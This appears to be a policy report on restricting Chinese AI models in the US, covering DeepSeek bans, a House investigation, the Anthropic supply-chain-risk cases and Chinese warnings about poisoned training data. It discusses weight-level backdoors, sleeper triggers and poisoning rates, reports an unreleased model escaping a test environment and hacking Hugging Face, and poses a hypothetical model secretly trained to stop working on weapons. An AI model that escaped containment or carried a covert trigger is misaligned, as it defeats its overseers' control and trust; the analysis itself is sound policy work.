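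The order's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's app and servers. Homeland Security cites the storage of data in China, the tracking of users, the chance that officials will type in sensitive information, and security flaws in the iPhone app. None of these concerns applies to weights on a disconnected government machine. The department also says the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content and "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* shows that the department supported the malware remark with research on the app. The difficulty of ruling out a backdoor would be a better justification for the ban on locally run copies. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to what she called the "over-generalization of national security".

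### Listed companies and the Commerce Department's powers

The Department of War also keeps a list of companies it considers Chinese military companies. It added Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Alibaba is challenging the department in court. The department's *Class Deviation* (2026), a memorandum, instructs contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a listed company during the case, except under a rule against doing business with firms whose lobbyists also work for listed companies. A judge has suspended that rule for Alibaba.

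An earlier version of the memorandum barred Pentagon officials from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies. That would stop the Pentagon from buying a service from Alibaba, but it would not obviously stop anyone from downloading Qwen's free weights, because that involves no purchase from Alibaba. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on a Commerce Department list that restricts exports to the company but doesn't prevent Americans from using its models.

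These rules do not cover most American companies. Outside the government, the regulations on exclusion orders, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), require only contractors and subcontractors to remove a product. The Commerce Department could regulate the others through its powers over foreign information and communications technology. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), by a former State Department official, suggests that the department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China, and describes two precedents.

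In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and antivirus software has privileged access to a user's computer, so the department judged the risk unacceptable however well the product worked. In January 2025 it banned a category of products, certain technology for internet-connected cars, from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A rule of either kind could cover Chinese models on American servers, and its definitions would determine whether it also covered models derived from them.

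### Bills and other proposals

Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. It would replace the focus on DeepSeek with a general rule, barring federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without an exception, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. The council that recommends exclusions would keep a list of such AI. Because the ban depends on who created a model, it should cover copies on American servers. Its effect on derived models would depend on how the council drew up the list. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) noted that nobody knew how much of this technology the agencies were already using.

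Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Supporters could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control them then.

The defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 is also unfinished. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee draft. The House version includes the programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the defence department. The programme would apply to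 American as well as Chinese models and would not exclude any supplier. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, lists bans on particular sources and new frameworks for supply-chain risk among the two chambers' proposals for the department.

The Trump administration is considering a milder measure for private business. According to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring American companies to disclose publicly any use of Chinese models. The aim is to discourage such use without a restriction that would anger industry or Beijing.

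| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who is bound | Covers a Chinese model on American servers? | Covers a derived model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | In force | Department of War, and contractors in their work for it | DeepSeek, yes; others only if the Secretary decides | Unclear |
| Section 6604 of the same act | In force | Intelligence agencies and those running their national security systems | Unclear | Unclear |
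| Homeland Security order | In force | Civilian agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek only | Yes, if built on DeepSeek |
| Chinese military companies list | In force | Department of War, when it signs contracts | Not obviously, if the weights are free | Not obviously |
| State bans | In force | State governments | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| Commerce Department powers | Available | Potentially any American company | Could do | Could do |
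| No Adversarial AI Act | Not passed | Federal agencies | Apparently | Unclear |
| Disclosure rule | Under discussion | American companies | Probably, but as disclosure, not a ban | Unclear |

### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China made the fullest official case for a wider ban in a report published on 20 November 2026. Their investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and what they had discussed with the models' developers. The committees later added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation. Over seven months they collected documents and internal evaluations, and met federal agencies, AI developers and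 researchers. They also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex.

The committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens in OpenRouter's American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, so the Chinese share was between 30% and 60%. The committees warn that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own machines. The figures could also overstate it, since a company that uses only OpenAI's models has little need for a service that switches between developers.

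Companies choose these models mainly because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. Access to an American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though the report doesn't estimate what it costs a company to run an open-weight model itself. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, told the committees that proprietary models offered limited flexibility. Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model, Composer 2. DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

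Much of the report is about economic dependence. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are losing heavily, with support from state funds and subsidised computing, and Beijing wants to turn their low prices into lasting dependence. Licence terms are already becoming less generous. Just Security notes that the licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. The committees also say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, and that American data-labelling companies are selling them training data.

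The committees' finding closest to backdoors is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. They didn't claim to have found a hidden trigger, and according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they didn't establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyber attack or a leak because of a Chinese model. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect. Research on detection supports the committees' view that testing is limited, but the limits apply equally to American models. To justify a ban on Chinese models, the committees also need a reason to think that something hidden is more likely in them. The public evidence for that is Beijing's power over its companies and a few studies of insecure code, and the classified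 annex may add to it.

The report's examples of actual harm concern misuse. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees also cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits without human help, nearly as well as an American model that its developer had held back as too dangerous. A ban on Chinese models in American agencies would not solve these problems, because attackers could still download the models.

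The committees made 12 recommendations. They want to extend the DeepSeek order to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to remove such models from sensitive functions, and nobody could use federal cyber security grants to buy them. The committees also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and guaranteed demand from federal buyers. Other proposals would have CISA coordinate reports of AI incidents and would create an independent board to investigate the serious ones.

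Under the heading "Know What Is Running," the committees recommend standards for establishing a model's origin and an AI bill of materials listing the models in companies' and agencies' systems. Composer 2 shows why these measures would be useful. Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it released Composer 2 in March 2026, and disclosed the connection only later. A contractor that adopted Composer 2 at launch could have made an honest inquiry and still not known that it was using a Chinese model.

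A bill of materials would fill that gap only if suppliers told the truth. An inspector could often check whether a model was derived from Kimi by comparing its weights with Kimi's published ones, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. But if a company offers its model only as an online service, the government would need a contractual right to inspect the weights. The comparison would also fail for a model distilled from a Chinese one into a different family, so any rule on derived models has to specify whether it covers distillation.

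DoorDash's precautions resemble those the cyber agencies recommend. It checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only safe formats, and treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Only the last precaution would limit a backdoor planted by the original developer. Uren found DoorDash's approach reassuring.

The investigation has already had some effect without any new law. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. It cited "geopolitical risk", which includes the possibility that Washington will ban the models.

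### The Huawei and ZTE precedent

The two committee chairmen write that the United States "has seen this movie before". In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen see the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police forces, farmers and power companies used widely before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

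The economic comparison is a good one because Chinese models are also cheap and good enough, and companies are building them into products faster than the government is deciding what to do. The longer the government waits, the more there will be to replace. Freshfields likewise treats section 1532 as a successor to the Huawei ban that Congress passed for fiscal year 2019.

A model is much harder to find than a radio on a mast. The chairmen acknowledge that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. The copies have no serial numbers, and no central record lists who has them. One Just Security article points out that a ban can't recall the copies, and another describes Chinese open-weight models as spreading in ways that are far harder to contain than physical supply chains. A ban therefore works best where the government already has a contract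 with the user and can demand records. It would be very hard to enforce against a small company that runs a renamed copy in its own office.

The Huawei rules include a test for products that contain something from an excluded supplier. For nuclear and homeland defence missions, the Pentagon may not buy any system that uses Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial or essential component. Congress could write a similar test for AI, banning any product that has an excluded model as an essential part, whatever the product's name. That would resolve much of the uncertainty about how section 1532 applies to derived models, although officials would still have to find out which products met the test.

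A downloaded model is easier to isolate than telephone equipment. Mobile network equipment has to be connected to do its job, and its owner normally relies on the manufacturer for updates and repairs. A downloaded model can run for years without the developer's help on a machine with no outside connection, so the developer can't alter it remotely or switch it off. This removes one of the main fears about Huawei. Isolation is less helpful against a backdoor like the one in the ministry's bid-rating model, because the trigger is in the material the model is given to process.

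The $5 billion is also a poor guide to what it would cost to replace Chinese models. The committees think replacement can take months, but no equipment would have to be removed from masts. A company that uses an unmodified model could switch to another and repeat its tests. Anysphere would have more work, because it would have to retrain its product on a different base model. For many users, the higher prices of American models would cost more than the switch itself. The open-weight programme the committees propose would reduce that cost if it produced a good alternative, which is a reason to start the programme before extending the ban.

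### Bans or standards

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued in a piece that Semafor summarised that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. She is right about data. Her argument answers most of the reasons Homeland Security gave for its order, and by her standard American companies could use Chinese weights on their own machines without much worry about leaks. But the server's owner has no control over what the developer trained into the weights. Just Security makes this objection, noting that Chinese models keep their political slant when they run locally.

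Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the problem with these models was that they were Chinese, not that they were open, and that there was "a potential for sleeper agents". The evidence so far supports only a potential. That may be enough to keep a model out of a weapons system, where the damage could be grave and officials can afford an alternative, but it is a weak reason to stop a travel company from using one to answer customers.

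Opponents of broad restrictions also point to what Americans would lose. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says calls for restrictions usually cite national security threats with little or no evidence. It compares a ban to the tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice in the United States while Chinese cars took over markets elsewhere. The comparison fits a ban on all American use better than a ban on federal use, which would leave most of the market open.

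In July 2026 dozens of companies signed a letter, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia, against "premature restrictions" on open models. In the copy that Microsoft published, they argue that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories have commercial interests in open models, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run them and Microsoft rents those people computers. But an open model did prove useful that same month, after one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Hugging Face defended itself with an open model of Chinese origin, because the safeguards on commercial American models stopped them from helping with security work. Rules for federal contractors could deprive other defenders of that option unless the rules allowed waivers like those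 in section 1532.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wants the United States to compete by producing better open models. He told Rogin and Frankel that simply banning Chinese models would be wrong, and that a federal agency should test every model, wherever it came from, for safety, privacy and resistance to cyber attack. His party's victory in November may give him a chance to pursue this. In April 2026 War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, published an argument for security standards over blanket bans.

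A Just Security article proposes combining tests with restrictions. The government would test Chinese models soon after their release and publish the results, then work with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model. Cloud companies and large buyers would adopt the standards first, and federal procurement would follow. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to decide which models and developers to restrict, and for which uses. The article argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies, and that basing it on test results would make it more likely to survive in court. It puts the cost of an adequate testing programme at $60 million a year.

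Testing has been slow so far, and money is not the only reason. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that CAISI took less than a week to test DeepSeek-R1 after its release, but the findings stayed unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. Cloud companies have not made up for the lack of government testing. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones. According to MacCarthy, the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

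The plan's weakness is its treatment of backdoors. Just Security lists "the presence of backdoors" among the things a test can measure, along with resistance to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, and proposes that a model meeting the standards should count as safe. Testers can measure how often a malicious instruction diverts an agent, but they can't establish that a model has no hidden trigger. A Chinese developer could plant one and still improve the model's scores on everything else. A certificate based on such tests might make buyers less careful.

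Standards also need someone to enforce them. The article's model for turning voluntary guidance into binding rules is a NIST standard on protecting sensitive information, which defence contractors now have to follow. In July 2026, however, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its scheme for certifying contractors' compliance and left them to assess themselves. Congress had chosen the same scheme as the basis for the AI security framework in section 1513. A contractor assessing itself is unlikely to find a backdoor that specialists with access to the model's weights might miss.

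Standards could avoid part of this problem by requiring other evidence besides test scores. A government could require any developer whose model will do sensitive work to open its training records, show who had access to the weights and let inspectors question its staff. Few Chinese developers could agree to this without Beijing's consent, so the effect might be close to a ban on Chinese models. But an American developer that refused would also be excluded, and officials could give the same reason for excluding both.

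## The Anthropic cases and the legal meaning of supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Department of War designated the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift two limits on how the department could use its model, Claude. Neither side claimed that anyone had found a hidden trigger in Claude, but the courts had to decide whether behaviour that a developer trains into its own model and discloses to the customer can count as tampering. Two courts reached opposite results under two statutes. Engineers use "supply-chain risk" for any flaw or tampering in an outside component, but in these statutes it is the legal test for excluding a supplier.

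### Two limits and an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin recounted the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

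On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling supplies needed for national security, to obtain Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He made formal determinations under both statutes on 3 March. The department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

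Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

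### Two definitions

Section 4713 is part of the same 2018 act that Homeland Security used to exclude DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Section 3252 is older and applies only to the Pentagon's most sensitive systems.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence policy act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who might act | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
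| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology products more generally |
| Intended or resulting harm | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other degrading of the system | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other manipulation of the product |

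Both definitions cover what someone "may" do, so officials don't have to prove that anyone has tampered with a product. Under either statute, the Secretary must also decide that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The legal argument is mostly about the words that follow "otherwise", which are "subvert" and "manipulate". "Subvert" implies hostility, but "manipulate" may not, since engineers routinely manipulate data. In section 4713, however, "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so a court could read it as covering only similarly hostile acts.

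### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 and set aside the designation under section 3252. She held that the statute targets "covert acts or hacks" and does not cover a supplier that openly takes a stand on contract terms. Congress was worried about suppliers slipping malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and Lin found no articulable reason to suspect that it would turn to sabotage because negotiations had failed.

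By then the government had abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model and change it. The evidence showed that once it hands over the model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov's monitoring system only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. The two limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

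In the litigation, "backdoor" mostly meant remote access of this kind. A backdoor in the weights works without any access after delivery, so the evidence about deployment doesn't rule one out. Lin noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test every new version of Claude before using it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss hidden biases. Research on detection offers a reason they might, but it applies to every developer's models and, given the government's concession, doesn't justify singling out Anthropic.

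Lin concluded that Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and criticised the department in public. She held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech and that the department had denied the company a fair process. The department had also broken its own rules by relying on a risk assessment from Michael instead of the required one from the under secretary for intelligence.

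The government did not act as if it feared a saboteur either. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cyber security abilities. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

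### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under section 4713. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*) against judicial interference during a war. On 25 September 2026, in case No. 26-1049, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

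Katsas read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic controls what Claude does through training, which includes teaching it to refuse some tasks and so deny users a function. On this reading, the company's ordinary work on its own product meets the definition of supply-chain risk. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

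*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had dropped the claim about altering deployed models in this case too. Katsas's reasoning did not depend on that claim, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude before delivery and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that wants current models has to keep accepting new ones, and each gives the developer another chance to change how the model behaves.

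That point about how AI differs from a finished piece of equipment is sound, but Claude's earlier refusals are weaker evidence about this dispute. The majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Yet the refusals that Lin's opinion describes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. The limits on weapons and surveillance were contract terms. Katsas's argument therefore depends on what Anthropic might train into a later version. He held that the department "reasonably feared" that the company would make Claude refuse work the department considered necessary and authorised.

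The majority also rejected Anthropic's other objections. It said the Secretary could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found any failure to give advance notice harmless, since Anthropic had responded later and the Secretary had not changed his mind. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation.

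Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. The two definitions allow both results, because a company can control its product's behaviour without being an adversary. But they don't explain the conflicting findings on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between the criticism and the government's actions.

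Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

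On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued two days later that this one probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under section 4713 remains in force for the department and its contractors. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

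### Four cases under both definitions

The courts decided only the first of the cases below. The answers for the others apply the judges' reasoning to facts they did not consider, and a future court might disagree.

| Case | Section 3252, as Lin read it | Section 4713, as the majority read it | Section 4713, as Henderson read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated refusal | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
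| Secret trigger | Covered if a hostile party might plant it | Covered | Covered |
| Vendor's remote update | Covered if there is reason to fear a hostile one | Probably covered if the vendor might withhold or change a function | Covered if it might be subversive and deceptive |
| State-mandated censorship | Arguable | Probably covered | Depends on whether it deceives the user |

Anthropic offered an openly stated refusal. Such a refusal has two of the four properties of a backdoor, because it is deliberate and a developer can train it into the weights. It may also have a kind of trigger, since the model refuses only certain requests, but it isn't hidden. The majority's definition is therefore wider than anything security researchers mean by a backdoor.

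A secret trigger planted for a hostile state fits every reading of supply-chain risk. A secret trigger with a decent motive is harder to classify. Suppose a developer worries about autonomous weapons and, without telling the Pentagon, trains its model to stop working whenever it is aiming one. The majority would treat this like an open refusal. Henderson's reading would presumably cover it because it is deliberate and deceptive, whatever the developer's motive. Under section 3252, the secrecy counts against the developer, but officials would still have to show that a company with humane intentions was an "adversary". The department's 2012 instructions attribute the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", which doesn't obviously include such a company.

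A remote update can repair a product or sabotage it. The SolarWinds hackers used one to get into federal agencies, and both legal definitions of supply-chain risk would cover the risk of a similar attack. Neither definition requires the supplier to be the attacker, so an innocent company with poor security could be a supply-chain risk if an adversary might use its updates in an attack.

Lin wrote that many defence technology suppliers could use an update to introduce unwanted functions undetected, and she did not think this ability made them adversaries. A law firm's analysis in The National Law Review argues that, under section 4713, any developer that can push an update might now qualify as a supply-chain risk, as might an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying. This goes somewhat beyond what the court decided, because Anthropic had also refused a term the department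 considered essential. A supplier that had never withheld anything could argue that the Secretary had no good reason to fear it would, but the majority's wording gives it little protection, so its case would depend on the evidence.

State-mandated censorship is the case closest to the Chinese models. A developer that trains its model to follow Beijing's line on Taiwan controls what the model does, and the model may then fail to give an American analyst an accurate answer. The majority's reading covers this whatever the developer's motive. Whether Section 3252 covers it is less certain. The Chinese government could well be an adversary, but it publishes its rules on AI content and applies them to everyone, which looks more like an overt position than a covert act. Under Henderson's reading, the form of the censorship would matter, because the user can see a refusal to discuss Taiwan but may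 be misled by a model that presents the official line as plain fact.

The two statutes would also require officials to know different things about Qwen3-Coder, which wrote weaker code when the prompt named an American defence contractor. Under section 3252, they would need some basis for thinking that a hostile party might use the model for sabotage. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, it might be enough that Alibaba's political training weakened the code, even if nobody planned that result. A pure accident might still fall outside section 4713's definition, which requires someone to do the manipulating.

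The majority's definition applies regardless of secrecy or motive, while Henderson requires deception and section 3252 requires an adversary. An agency trying to exclude a suspected backdoor would find the majority's definition easiest to use, because investigators can rarely establish intent from a model's weights. But this advantage is smaller than it seems, because section 3252 already lets officials act on a risk. They need a reason to suspect the supplier, but not proof that it has planted anything.

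### Reliable tools and suppliers with limits

A soldier whose software fails in combat is in equal danger whether a foreign spy or a conscientious engineer caused the failure, so a military has good reason to care about what a model does rather than why. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objects that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Katsas and Rao expressed similar worries at the hearing in May. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

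An unelected company that can refuse a category of lawful operations has some influence over military policy. The majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government but argued that a supplier can decline to sell a product for work the product can't do safely.

However, an openly stated limit creates less uncertainty than a hidden trigger, because a commander who knows that Claude is not available for autonomous weapons can choose another model before the operation begins. The argument from reliability therefore mainly supports buying from another supplier, which the department could do without calling Anthropic a security risk. Amodei had offered to help the department make that switch.

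The government answers that Claude also reaches the department inside other companies' products. If the Pentagon only stopped buying from Anthropic, a contractor could still build Claude into planning software, and officers might not know that the limits came with it. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to have ways to deal with subcontractors. The problem is still real, and it is the best justification for a measure that binds contractors as well as the department, but it doesn't explain why that measure has to be one that Congress designed for sabotage.

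Critics of the D.C. Circuit's ruling worry that its definition of supply-chain risk is too broad. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. CCIA, an industry association, takes a similar view in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Some of the examples go too far. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would be a supply-chain risk, but section 4713 concerns information technology, not transport.

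The worry is well founded for AI developers, because all the leading American companies train their models to refuse some requests. If training a refusal is manipulation, each of them satisfies the first part of the definition, and its position depends on whether officials object to the particular refusal. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. But the majority was willing to accept "a clean break", which suggests that a court won't examine those findings closely, at least in wartime.

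Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, supported the request for a rehearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. The majority's reading may also harm security by discouraging disclosure. A government worried about hidden behaviour wants suppliers to disclose everything they have trained a model to do, but under this reading, a supplier that discloses a limit gives the government grounds to exclude it and might never face the question if it said nothing. The definition doesn't count disclosure in a supplier's favour, although suppliers that lie would still risk losing their contracts and perhaps prosecution.

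Congress could draw the distinction that the majority declined to. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a defence bill for 2027 contained language to stop the government from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk merely for declining contract terms. The effect would depend on which statute the bill changed. Amending section 3252 alone would confirm what Lin has already held and leave the broader power in section 4713 unchanged.

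## How China, Europe and other governments treat the threat

China's security ministry has described a backdoor in a model's weights more precisely than any American order against DeepSeek does, but it has not named a model that contains one. China's approval system keeps American models off its public market and doesn't depend on finding a backdoor. The European Union and the United Kingdom mostly ask developers from any country to guard against poisoning. Several other governments have restricted DeepSeek, mainly because of where its app sends data.

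### China's warnings about poisoned data

China's Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence and secret police agency, warned about contaminated training data on 5 August 2025. It cited research in which harmful outputs rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text was false, according to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025). *啥？AI也可能被“投毒”* (Chen, 2025) also reports a 7.2% rise when only 0.001% of the text was false.

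Neither article names the research. It may be *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, a 2025 study in Nature Medicine in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. These models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. If this is the ministry's source, its figures cover only medical answers. They are also hard to interpret without a starting rate. If 10% of answers were harmful to begin with, a rise of 11.2% could bring the rate to 21.2% if it is measured in percentage points, or to only 11.1% if it is relative to the starting rate.

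This kind of poisoning has no trigger, and much of the ministry's warning concerned accidents, such as AI models learning from false text that earlier models generated. The ministry proposed closer supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning. Dong Jiwei, who heads a Chinese company's AI research institute, told Chen that users could put the same question to several AI tools and compare the answers, a simple form of ensemble.

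Chinese experts disagreed about how much to blame foreigners. Shen Yang of Tsinghua University told Zou that deliberate manipulation was usually isolated, not a coordinated conspiracy. Zhang Xi of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications warned of campaigns to insert content contrary to "core socialist values", citing foreign models that had generated separatist content about Tibet. Zhang wanted malicious poisoning to be a crime. He also pointed to a domestic weakness: Chinese text makes up only 1.3% of the world's training data for large models, so Chinese developers rely on machine translations and synthetic text.

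Later official statements put more weight on politics. In December 2025 the ministry warned of models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives", according to the China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media and official language. American officials similarly complain that Chinese models are biased toward Chinese perspectives.

The ministry's warning of 21 April 2026 is the one that describes a backdoor. In *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, a report for state television, Wang (2026) explains that an attacker can use fine-tuning, plug-ins or tampered interfaces to hide instructions in a model's weights. The model works normally until it encounters a certain keyword or type of product, then gives false information prepared by the attacker. The ministry considered this harder to detect than poisoned data and a direct threat to AI in government, medicine and finance.

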